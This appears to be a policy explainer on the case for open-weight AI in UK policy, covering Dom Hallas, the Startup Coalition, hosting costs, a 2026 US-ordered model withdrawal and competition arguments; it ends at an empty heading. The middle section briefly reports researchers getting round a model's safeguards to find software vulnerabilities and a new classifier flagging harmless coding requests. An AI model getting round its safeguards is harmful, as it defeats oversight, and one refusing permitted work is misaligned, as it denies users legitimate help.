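# Dom Hallas and the case for open-source and open-weight AI in UK policy

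## Who Dom Hallas is and what he has said about open models

Dom Hallas is the executive director of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies the UK government on behalf of technology startups. He is associated with the argument that UK policy should protect AI models whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The argument is that startups build products on these models, and that the models limit the power of a few large firms.

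Hallas did not mention open-source or open-weight models in his general statements on AI policy in November 2023 or on the government's legislative plans in May 2026. He may have discussed them elsewhere, since City AM lists four articles under his name, including one with a headline that begins "AI rules cannot". His deputy, Vinous Ali, has addressed the subject directly in Parliament.

### The Startup Coalition and its backers

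Before he became a lobbyist, Hallas was a civil servant in the Brexit department and worked at Bloomberg Philanthropies, according to the staff profiles in Praetura's *Get to know Startup Coalition*. His London Tech Week speaker page, *Dom Hallas*, says he sits on the government's Digital Economy Council and its Tech and Telecoms Trade Advisory Group, and on the board of Allied for Startups, a global startup association. Seats like these give him access to officials that leaves little public record.

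Mike Butcher, editor-at-large of the news site TechCrunch, and Jeff Lynn, co-founder of the investment platform Seedrs, founded the Startup Coalition in 2010 as Coadec, the Coalition for a Digital Economy. In written evidence on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, it said its community included over 4,000 startups and investors. It says it played a part in the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm, the pandemic-era Future Fund and the Scale-up visa. Its community may not agree about open models, because companies that sell access to their own models have reasons to keep the weights private that companies building on somebody else's model don't share.

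The Coalition's largest piece of work on the sector is its *AI Index* of January 2026, which profiles the 1,000 UK AI startups that have raised the most private capital. For the Index, Dacombe and Ali (2026) took data from the company database Beauhurst and added a survey of founders and roundtable discussions. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing capacity for AI, supported the work and wrote the foreword; Computer Weekly's *UK's AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive* calls it the sponsor. CoreWeave writes in the foreword that the startups have raised over £45 billion, but Computer Weekly and City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) both report more than £20 billion raised and a combined valuation above £45 billion. CoreWeave seems to have mistaken the valuation for the money raised.

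CoreWeave rents out processors and earns money whether its customers run open or closed models, so the sponsorship gives the Coalition no obvious reason to favour or oppose open weights. CoreWeave does have a stake in building British data centres, and puts its own investment in them at £2.5 billion. One of the Index's nine recommendations is to double down on AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Another is to give startups access to the AI Research Resource, the state's pool of computing for research. None of the nine headings concerns open models.

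### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a closed model. OpenAI kept the weights, and customers used the model through the ChatGPT website or an API, a paid connection between a customer's software and a model that someone else runs. The developer can therefore change the price, alter the model or withdraw it, and the customer has no copy to keep using.

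Ling 3.0 Flash is an open-weight model from InclusionAI, the AI arm of the Chinese company Ant Group. According to The Decoder, InclusionAI put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work with almost no conditions. A startup can run the model on its own machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to suit a task. InclusionAI also sells access through an API, so customers can use the model as they would a closed one. The MIT licence does not require developers to publish their training data, and many open-weight developers don't.

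The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, go further. When the institute released the first of them in February 2024, it published the weights, the training data, the code for training and testing, and saved copies of the model from successive stages of training. Outsiders can study how the model was trained and, with enough computing power, could train it again. Few people dispute that this is open source, but they disagree about how much less a developer can release and still use the term.

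An open-source software licence grants the right to use, study, change and share the source code, which is what programmers edit. An AI model has no exact counterpart to source code. Developers can alter its weights by fine-tuning, but nobody can tell from the weights which data the original developer used or how. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not all of the data itself. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected that this weakens the meaning of the term. Meta used the term more loosely, calling its Llama models open source under a licence that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users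 to ask its permission. In August 2026, Baker (2026), who co-founded Mozilla, one of the largest open-source projects, still treated the definition as unsettled in *Europe and Open Source AI Beyond Licenses*.

Legal duties can depend on whether a model counts as open source. The EU's AI Act exempts general-purpose models under free and open-source licences from some obligations, unless they pose systemic risk, which gives developers a reason to want the label. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, accuses open-source developers of using talk of "democratization" and "innovation" to seek exemptions they have not earned, and his example of an open developer is the Allen Institute, which makes OLMo. A British law that protected "open-source AI" might cover OLMo but not Llama, or cover both, depending on the definition Parliament chose. The weights and a permissive licence give a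 startup most of what it wants from an open model, the freedom to run, adapt and keep it, without the training data.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives a different reason for separating the terms in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It argues that the case for open-source software does not apply unchanged to open-weight AI, because nobody can recall weights after release and users can easily remove a model's safeguards.

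### Hallas's statements, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the month the UK hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Startup Coalition published *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* with two think tanks, Onward and the Tony Blair Institute. The partners spoke to more than 50 founders and made 13 recommendations. In the launch statement, published by the Tony Blair Institute, Hallas called the government's safety work, and the summit in particular, "vital". He then discussed the other difficulties startups face and said the aim was to show how the UK could "not just have the safest AI ecosystem but the best one too".

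The recommendations were to widen a visa for skilled migrants, buy more processors for startups to use, and renew the Enterprise Investment Scheme, which gives tax relief to people who invest in young companies. The partners also listed unclear regulation as one of the four main obstacles. In his statement, Hallas did not present safety and growth as conflicting or oppose rules on the most capable models. Both supporters and opponents of restricting the release of weights could have agreed with the statement.

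His May 2026 newsletter, *The King's Speech*, is more openly a lobbyist's document. He wrote it on the day of the speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for laws in the coming session. Hallas counted 37 bills and draft bills and picked out seven that founders "need to care about". The newsletter discusses AI mainly in connection with the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create fast-tracked pilot schemes and sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Hallas wrote that the Coalition had pushed for these and was "very pleased", and he promised that it would "always lean on the side of radical growth".

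Two other newsletter entries concern market power. In one, Hallas welcomed the Competition Reform Bill because it would speed up the work of the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, but he did not connect the bill with AI companies. In the other, he made his only complaint about monopoly, as he feared that the government's digital identity scheme would push out the private firms already selling such services. Hallas plainly dislikes seeing startups crowded out by a dominant supplier, but in the newsletter he does not apply that concern to OpenAI or Google, or propose open weights as the remedy.

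### What the Coalition has said

The Coalition's papers and witnesses fill in some of what is missing. In a July 2025 Startup Coalition paper on data, Ali (2025) observed that developers train most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, outside the UK. She saw the British opportunity in "leveraging the pre-trained models and fine-tuning them". This is an argument for building on other people's models, but it supports open weights only if startups cannot get what they need from closed developers, some of whom have sold fine-tuning through their APIs.

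In December 2025 Ali made a different request to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's *AI and copyright* (2025) records her asking for a broad exemption that would let companies copy protected works to train commercial AI. UK law then allowed such copying only for non-commercial research. She argued that startups could not afford the licensing deals that large developers were signing with publishers. She also warned that startups could not meet a duty to disclose each work in their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the stricter definitions of open source, which require a developer to publish its data. A startup lobby may want other companies to publish their weights and still oppose a duty on its own members to disclose their training records.

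The following month, the Coalition focused on deregulation. It urged ministers to press ahead with the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox programme, and to find and remove laws that hold back growth, according to MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026).

Ali discussed open models before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 16 June 2026. Alison Griffiths, a member of the committee, asked how far small businesses depend on large technology providers. Ali replied that the events of the previous few days had shown that relying on one model provider is a supply chain risk, according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). She did not describe the events, though she had referred earlier to "the Anthropic story". Four days before the hearing, the US Commerce Department had used export controls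 to make Anthropic, which develops Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in an October 2026 analysis of American model licensing.

Her solution was a mix of suppliers. She said users in secure or heavily regulated settings might want a model they could take offline so that "it cannot be switched off". Open weights meet that need because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer or its government later decides. A closed developer can also install a model on a customer's own isolated machines, but on terms the developer sets. On the choice between proprietary and open-source models, she said only that "there is a role for all those".

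Ali's support for open models was real but modest. She treated them as one kind of supply among several and asked for no law to protect their release. In the same answer, she said she wanted the UK to "remain open", by which she meant open to suppliers of both kinds. She had also told the committee that building a British large language model was "possibly not" where the country would win, and that its strength lay in applications. The Coalition's separate paper on AI partnerships is more relevant to competition than to the release of weights.

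Allied for Startups, which has Hallas on its board, has been blunter. In *Open Source*, a piece about the EU's AI Act, the association warned that rules on general-purpose AI could have a "chilling effect on the open-source community". Hallas did not sign the piece, and it may not reflect his own view.

### The promised law on frontier models

Until 2024 the government left AI to existing regulators. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) reaffirmed this approach that February. Labour won the July election, and its first King's Speech promised to seek legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". UKTN's *Getting AI legislation right for startups must start with a shared definition*, an opinion piece from the following month, cites a Financial Times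 report that ministers had in mind a bill aimed at "ChatGPT-style models", which would make developers' voluntary agreements with the government legally binding. The outline left open how such duties would apply to a developer that publishes its weights and so no longer controls who runs the model.

Tina Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, made the clearest parliamentary statement of the case associated with Hallas. In November 2024 she told the government to "avoid policies that limit open source AI development or exclude innovative smaller players", Computer Weekly reported in *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

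The government kept delaying the bill. In the Lords exchange of September 2025 recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), the minister would say only that the promised consultation would not come that month. Hallas's list of May 2026 includes no frontier AI bill, but he was choosing what mattered to founders from a longer programme, so the omission is weaker evidence than an omission from the full programme would be. A government may also introduce bills that a King's Speech leaves out. The 2024 promise was probably still unfulfilled in December 2026.

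Campaigners were still pressing for binding rules in 2026. One of them, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, said in Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* that voluntary codes and industry self-regulation were not enough. In the Lords exchange the previous September, he had urged ministers to support open-source AI as a simpler way to gain national control over the technology without paying to train the UK's own models. He evidently sees no contradiction between protecting open models and regulating AI by statute.

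## Open models as the base on which startups build

The economic argument for protecting open weights is that most startups cannot afford to train a large model, but open weights let them adapt one cheaply and keep control of the result. On this view, a law restricting the release of weights would hurt startups more than it would hurt larger companies.

There is good evidence that training costs too much for most startups. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained two language models from scratch on a budget of $50 million, according to the *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) from OpenUK, a non-profit that represents the UK's open-technology sector. In Britain, the government's Sovereign AI Fund received over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to its announcement *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). A GPU-hour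 is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. The average request was for about 335,000 hours, worth roughly £1 million at the value the government puts on its own processors. Applicants have little reason to ask for less than they want, so the figure may overstate their needs. Some applicants are building their own frontier models, but they too are asking the state for processors.

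### From download to replacement

A startup begins by downloading the weights. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes when each is stored at two bytes, or about 14 when each is compressed to half a byte. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a model of this size, Qwen 3.8 27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop in November 2026. The largest open models need several data-centre processors.

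The startup then fine-tunes the model on examples of the inputs it expects and the outputs it wants. TLC LIVE, a tutoring company, took a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and trained it on 550,000 minutes of transcribed explanations from more than 300 UK teachers. It charges students £10 a month for the resulting maths and English tutor. *Capability, control and growth* (2026), a study that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Public First, describes the case.

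The startup must then run the model on processors it buys or rents, or pay a hosting company to run it. If it hosts the model itself, it must add capacity as it gains customers and fix the service when it fails. A car manufacturer's representative told Public First that an API provider carries much of this burden, but "with open-source AI, that burden sits with you". The startup may also take on legal duties. Under current UK guidance, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own machines is more likely to count as a data controller, which must document how it handles personal data.

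When a better model appears, the startup downloads it and repeats the fine-tuning on the same examples, because the old fine-tuned weights are no use in the new model. It then compares the two models on its own tests, and it can keep the old one running until it is ready to switch.

A startup that rents a closed model skips most of this work. It sends text to the API, pays for each token (a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word) and can often move to a newer model by changing a line of code. But its data goes to the supplier, and the supplier decides when to retire models. If the supplier offers fine-tuning, the startup normally cannot take the adapted weights elsewhere.

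### What hosting costs

Suppose running a model on its own servers costs a startup a fixed amount F a month plus h per million tokens, while an API charges c per million tokens. For T million tokens a month, hosting costs F + hT and the API costs cT. If c is greater than h, hosting is cheaper when T is above F/(c − h). Otherwise, hosting is never cheaper.

This example is illustrative. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top public model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. An application that reads three tokens for each one it writes would pay an average of $16 per million, or £12 at the exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound implied by figures in Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. For hosting, the example uses the government's June 2026 valuation of 160,000 GPU-hours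 at just over £500,000, or about £3.13 an hour, which is not a market quotation. The calculation assumes that processors run for 730 hours a month and that the hourly rate covers electricity, so h is zero.

| Set-up | F, per month | c, per million tokens | Hosting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | £2,281 | £12 | 190 million tokens a month |
| Eight processors | £18,250 | £12 | 1.5 billion |
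| Eight processors and £7,000 of an engineer's time | £25,250 | £12 | 2.1 billion |
| Eight processors, API price ten times lower | £18,250 | £1.20 | 15.2 billion |

If each customer request uses 2,000 tokens, the startup with one processor needs about 95,000 requests a month to break even, and the startup with eight needs about 760,000. Many young companies have far less traffic than that. The example also overstates the case for hosting an open model, because a model that fits on one processor is unlikely to match Anthropic's best model, and a startup with an easy task could rent a cheaper closed model.

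The last row of the table shows the case where a closed model at a tenth of the price is good enough for the task. The startup would then have to process about 5,800 tokens a second, around the clock, before hosting an open model saved money. Eight processors might not reach that rate with a large model.

Anthropic also cut its prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and a cut of that size raises the break-even volume in the example by a quarter. The cost of running open models has fallen too, by between six- and fifty-fold in three years, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Even so, cost is a poor reason for most new startups to run their own servers, and control is a better one.

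### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

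The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A similar order could not have switched off Kimi for people who had already downloaded it.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A startup with a coding product built on Fable 5 could not keep using the earlier version.

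The damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access*. A startup with accounts at two closed developers could have switched between them without hosting anything, which is part of what Ali meant when she recommended a mix of suppliers to MPs.

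The episode matters more as a precedent. Lwin (2026), in *AI Openness Report*, reports that James Drayson, who runs the British company Locai Labs, said the episode had turned "a hypothetical concern into a reality" and was moving customers back towards their own servers. His company sells customised open models, so he gains from that concern. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that the UK could not rely on its allies and should fix startup funding and build more of its own technology.

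### How many startups use open models

Nobody seems to have counted how many UK startups build on open rather than closed models. The most similar surveys cover other groups, and their results changed between 2025 and 2026.

In mid-2025, closed models were ahead of open ones. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies and found spending concentrating on a few closed models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which the survey found to be the market leader. According to Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*, the annual State of AI Report surveyed 1,183 people, including startup staff, mainly in the US, UK and EU, and found that companies preferred buying API access to building or fine-tuning models.

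By May 2026, more developers were using open models than closed ones. The research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached customers less often, with 51% of their users running them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers attributed this far more to deployment, scaling and maintenance than to the quality of the models.

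That gap comes mainly from large companies. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of professional developers who used closed models had them in production, and the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57% at companies of every size. Small firms therefore seem to manage open models about as well as closed ones. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that the same research found closed models still led on reasoning and complex work by AI agents. A startup whose product depends on those abilities may have no open model good enough.

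Traffic data show a faster change. On Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to models from many suppliers, open-weight models handled 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The gateway covers only part of the market. Its customers also generally use models hosted by others, so they can lose access overnight, as Fable 5's users did. If the model is open-weight, though, they can move it to another host or download it.

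### The Public First estimate

Public First polled 541 senior decision-makers in UK businesses in November and December 2025. A third of businesses had adopted an open-source AI tool. Only 15% of small and medium-sized businesses had built on one in-house, compared with 28% of large businesses. Most small businesses are not technology startups, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about the companies Hallas represents.

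The study's best-known figure is £40 billion of additional growth by 2035 if businesses adopt open-source AI faster and more widely. To estimate this, Public First took an American database of the tasks in each occupation and used a language model to judge whether AI could help with each task, whether legal or ethical concerns stood in the way, and whether fine-tuning would improve the result. It then converted the results to UK occupations, added them up by sector using shares of the wage bill, and assumed that adoption would follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off.

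Public First considers £40 billion a low estimate because it excludes any savings from open models being cheaper to run. The figure could also be too high, because it relies on a language model to assess which jobs benefit from customisation, and closed developers can supply some of that customisation. The scenarios concern faster adoption, so the figure does not estimate what the UK would lose if Parliament restricted the release of weights. Public First describes its findings as independent, but Meta had an interest in them because it developed Llama, the model behind the study's main case studies.

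### Government support and the proposed national lab

Public First's proposals include a tax credit for open-source AI research, costing £69 million a year, and a £100 million fund to help businesses adopt the technology. The government has offered less. On June 10, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced an Open-Source AI Builder Fund for the best projects from a government hackathon, along with mentoring and a board of ten developers under 30 to advise him. He said in *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) that the best AI tools "won't be built behind closed doors by a handful of companies". The fund provides the 160,000 GPU-hours used in the hosting example, less than half of what the average applicant to the Sovereign AI Fund requested.

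Two weeks later the government promised up to £60 million over six years for two university research labs. One of them, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, according to *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Startups may benefit eventually, but the lab is doing basic research. The government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on July 20. Narayan kept his job, however, and was still announcing contracts for British AI companies in December (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). None of this support gives anyone a legal right to publish weights.

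The Tony Blair Institute, the Startup Coalition's partner on its 2023 roadmap, argues in *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) against paying for a British frontier model. It proposes a permanent UK Open-Source AI Lab, which would grow out of the government's in-house AI team. The lab would fine-tune open models for sectors such as health, prepare datasets that startups could use, build shared tools for government departments and help maintain the open-source software that AI depends on. Some of this is the work that small companies find hardest. The institute accepts that open models are unlikely ever to overtake the best closed ones, but argues that many users need a smaller model suited to their task.

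Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, agrees that Britain should not build a frontier model but disagrees about the institution. Lwin quotes her as wanting a foundation to look after British open-source projects, "not a lab or a policy shop". She sees better prospects for the UK in the software around models, such as tools for AI agents.

### Chinese weights and the effect of a restriction

A startup that avoids American APIs will often end up with a Chinese model. Chinese models made up 50 to 60% of new open-model adoption in the months before February 2026, compared with 25 to 30% for American ones, according to the Tony Blair Institute's paper on middle powers. Locai Labs, which builds models for British users, starts from Chinese weights or from the American chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models. The American legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according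 to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

Chinese developers could stop publishing their best weights. OpenUK reports that China's current five-year plan puts more emphasis on making money from open source. In July 2026 it described rumours of an American ban on Chinese open models, though it thought informal pressure more likely. A ban or informal pressure could hurt a British startup with American customers.

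Defenders of open weights can answer that startups have other sources, including Nemotron, Google's Gemma and the French developer Mistral, and that a startup can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending any data to China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, urged the UK in October 2026 to adopt open models for critical work. Nvidia would profit, since it sells the processors that run them. A startup that follows his advice still depends on a foreign company for its chips, and the Tony Blair Institute warns that open models alone do not remove this kind of dependence.

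The best weights come from abroad, which also weakens the argument about regulation. If Parliament restricted only what developers in the UK could publish, British startups could still download Qwen and Kimi. They would lose far more if the law covered hosting or use, or if the US and China imposed their own restrictions. Locai Labs is more exposed than most because it publishes its own fine-tuned models, but a law aimed only at the most powerful systems might not cover them.

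It is also uncertain that startups would suffer most from a restriction on open models. Large businesses are more likely to have built on open-source tools, according to Public First's poll, so a restriction could affect more of them. They also have more money and staff to find a substitute, and the developer of a closed model is more likely to install a private copy for a bank than for a company of ten people. A restriction would do the most harm to startups that cannot send their data to a supplier or that need to alter the model. Those that use an open model only because it is cheap could pay more for a closed one.

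## Open models as a check on concentrated market power

The competition argument for protecting open weights is that publicly downloadable models limit the prices and terms that owners of closed models can impose. If so, a law that makes open release harder protects those owners from competition, even if Parliament did not intend it to.

Open models limit what developers of closed models can charge. Suppose a customer values a closed model at V per million tokens and an open model, which does the job less well, at W. The closed developer charges p, a hosting company charges k to run the open model, and switching would cost the customer s, spread over the tokens it expects to use. The customer stays as long as V − p is at least W − k − s, so the developer can charge up to k + s + (V − W) without losing the customer.

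In a hypothetical case where hosting costs £2, switching costs £1 and the difference in quality is worth £5, the ceiling is £8. An open model that narrows the quality difference to £1 lowers the ceiling to £4. Rivalry between closed developers may already keep prices below the ceiling. Open weights also let any number of companies host the same model, which keeps the hosting price, k, near the cost of running it.

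A ban on new open releases would leave existing copies in use, but closed models would keep improving, so V − W would grow and the ceiling would rise. How much this matters depends on how good open models would otherwise have been. Lü (2026), of the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had matched leading closed American models on several benchmarks in July 2026, at a fraction of the running cost. Lü put the average gap between the best open and closed models at 3.3%. The gap could still be wide on the hardest work, where a closed developer can still charge a great deal.

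### Models, computing power and distribution

In April 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned that large companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, dominated AI through more than 90 partnerships and investments, according to ITPro's *UK competition watchdog says it has "very real concerns"*. The regulator was worried about the companies' control of inputs such as computing power, their control of routes to customers, and the partnerships themselves. Open weights affect some of these concerns more than others.

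Open models reduce concentration most in the market for models themselves. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, cited an estimate that a frontier model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop within three years. One published set of weights lets thousands of companies compete with the developers who can afford this, but they can keep competing only if somebody keeps paying to train new models and publishes the weights.

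Open models need processors just as closed ones do. A startup that can move open weights between hosts has some bargaining power over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but little over Nvidia if all three run the model on Nvidia's chips. The Startup Coalition (2025) told the CMA that much of the computing power for British AI would come from the largest cloud companies, and asked the regulator not to damage the case for investing in that computing power. Small models can run on a laptop without the cloud, but they cannot do everything startups need.

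Open weights help least with distribution, meaning the office software, phones and search engines through which people come across AI. Microsoft can put an assistant in software that a company already pays for, while a rival with a free model must still persuade that company to buy a second product. The Startup Coalition (2026) made this complaint to the CMA in May 2026, during the regulator's investigation of business software. It said startups could not displace a component that was "already bundled, pre-installed or pre-paid for, regardless of relative quality", and that the same problem would arise next with AI products. Free weights may even help the incumbent, which can build them into its own bundle.

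### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In AI, the argument is that officials know less about the technology than the companies do, so they rely on the largest developers for advice, and those developers recommend duties that they can meet. The cost of a £1 million audit equals 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion, but half of revenue for a startup with £2 million. Some duties would also favour closed models. A developer can monitor users and cut them off if they reach its model through an API, but not if they run published weights themselves, so a duty to do either would amount to a ban on open release.

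Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, made this argument to the Lords committee, warning against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. The firm invests in startups that would have to comply with the rules, so it has an interest in opposing them. The committee noted that both sides had organised. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted open science. Meta also ran a programme with the consultancy Accenture on the CMA's principles for AI competition. *Open Loop UK Program Report* (Naidoo, Nugteren and Shah, 2025) describes the programme and makes recommendations.

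The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to look closely at who drafted a rule and whether small firms can comply with it. But a restriction that a company profits from may still be justified.

### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

The committee heard 41 expert witnesses before it reported in February 2024. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British developer of open models, told the committee that weak action on digital competition had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted ministers to make open innovation and competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

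The peers accepted half of his request. They recommended making market competition an explicit policy objective, but said this did not mean favouring open models over closed ones. They thought Britain, with its many mid-sized technology businesses, would gain most from a mixture of the two, and asked that regulation not stifle "low-risk" providers of open models. But they also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and saw a danger in powerful models that nobody could recall.

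The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It thought officials could be captured through groupthink and a narrow circle of advisers as well as through lobbying. It recommended that departments measure how new rules affected competition, have people argue against their proposals, train officials in the technology and consult publicly on technical standards. The committee also examined the investments of Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the government's AI Safety Institute. It found no suggestion that they had influenced policy, but wanted appointees like him to confirm publicly within six months how they had dealt with any conflicts of interest.

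The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, had told the inquiry that if open models could be frozen at their current abilities, "we would be very much in favour of it", but he worried about the next generation. Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, took the same position in the government's formal reply in April. She accepted that open-source AI would promote competition and promised that any rules on highly capable models would be targeted, to limit the harm to open-source work. The government also cited new powers for the CMA, in a bill then before Parliament, as a way to address competition.

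Tina Stowell, the committee's chair, was not satisfied, and in May she again asked for competition to be an explicit objective, this time "embedded within the design and review process for new policies and standards", according to Wired-Gov, which republishes official notices. Donelan replied two weeks later that competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation, and that ministers would consider the effect on competition before legislating. She rejected the concern about reliance on outside experts, saying that the government had hired its own and that the AI Safety Institute would not set regulation. But some of those hires came from the leading AI companies, so they made the government less dependent on outside advice but did not necessarily widen the range of views it heard.

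Labour was in office by the time the Lords debated the report that November. In her speech, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell warned against policies that limit open-source AI but also supported safety rules. She wanted tests for only the largest and riskiest models, because a lower threshold would catch new entrants. She said that no government should pick winners, but that the companies running the most powerful models must not be able to "throttle the kind of disruptive innovators that will power our future growth". She expected most of the economic benefit to come from applications, which is close to the Startup Coalition's view of where Britain can win. This makes access to models on fair terms more important than whether the models are open.

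### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement of the competition argument is now an American open letter written by large companies. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Dell, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter. That week a White House official had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 (training on its outputs), according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. The US treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions.

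The signatories argue that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud providers and application companies as well as among model developers. They say open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but they say prohibition is the wrong response and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow laws against its unlawful use.

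Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, both joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The list had passed 270 names by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and included Amazon and CoreWeave, the sponsor of the Startup Coalition's *AI Index*. Neither the Coalition nor Anthropic was on it. Anthropic published its own position and said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

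In the simplest version of the capture argument, incumbents want open models restricted. Google and Microsoft told the Lords inquiry that powerful open models needed more guardrails, but two and a half years later both signed a public letter opposing early restrictions, which is hard to square with that argument. Signing the letter took little effort, however, and does not commit either company to publishing its best weights.

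Many of the signatories sell something that customers need more of when models are cheap. For Nvidia, as Fortune pointed out, it is chips. In March 2026 Nvidia also announced a plan to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which Lü sees as a way to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents out computing power through its Azure cloud, so it can earn money from open models and avoid depending on one closed supplier. Meta can use free models to undercut rivals that charge for theirs. The venture capital firms want cheap models for the startups they fund. Two of them, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, in effect signed twice, because the Chinese technology site Huxiu noted that they had led the creation of another signatory, the lobby group American Innovators Network.

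This suggests that when open weights lower the price of models, much of the money saved goes to companies that already dominate chips, cloud services and business software. The signatories may still be right about competition among models.

### When the funders stop

Startups rely on Alibaba, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few heavily funded developers to pay for training most of the best open models, and each can stop when publishing no longer suits it. The copies already released would remain, but the check on prices would weaken as closed models pulled ahead. Defenders of open models can fairly reply that these companies publish for different reasons, so they are unlikely to stop together. That is less reassuring for a startup that needs the very best open model, since only one or two companies may supply it at any time.

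Calling models "open" can also make the market look more competitive than it is. The limit on company size in Meta's Llama licence covered some of the rivals best able to turn the model into a competing service. Other developers publish a smaller model and keep their strongest one closed, and the weaker model puts little pressure on the price of the stronger one. OpenAI has released open alternatives, but Fortune describes its focus as closed systems. A law that protected every release labelled open would protect some that do very little for competition.

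### Startup deals and merger control

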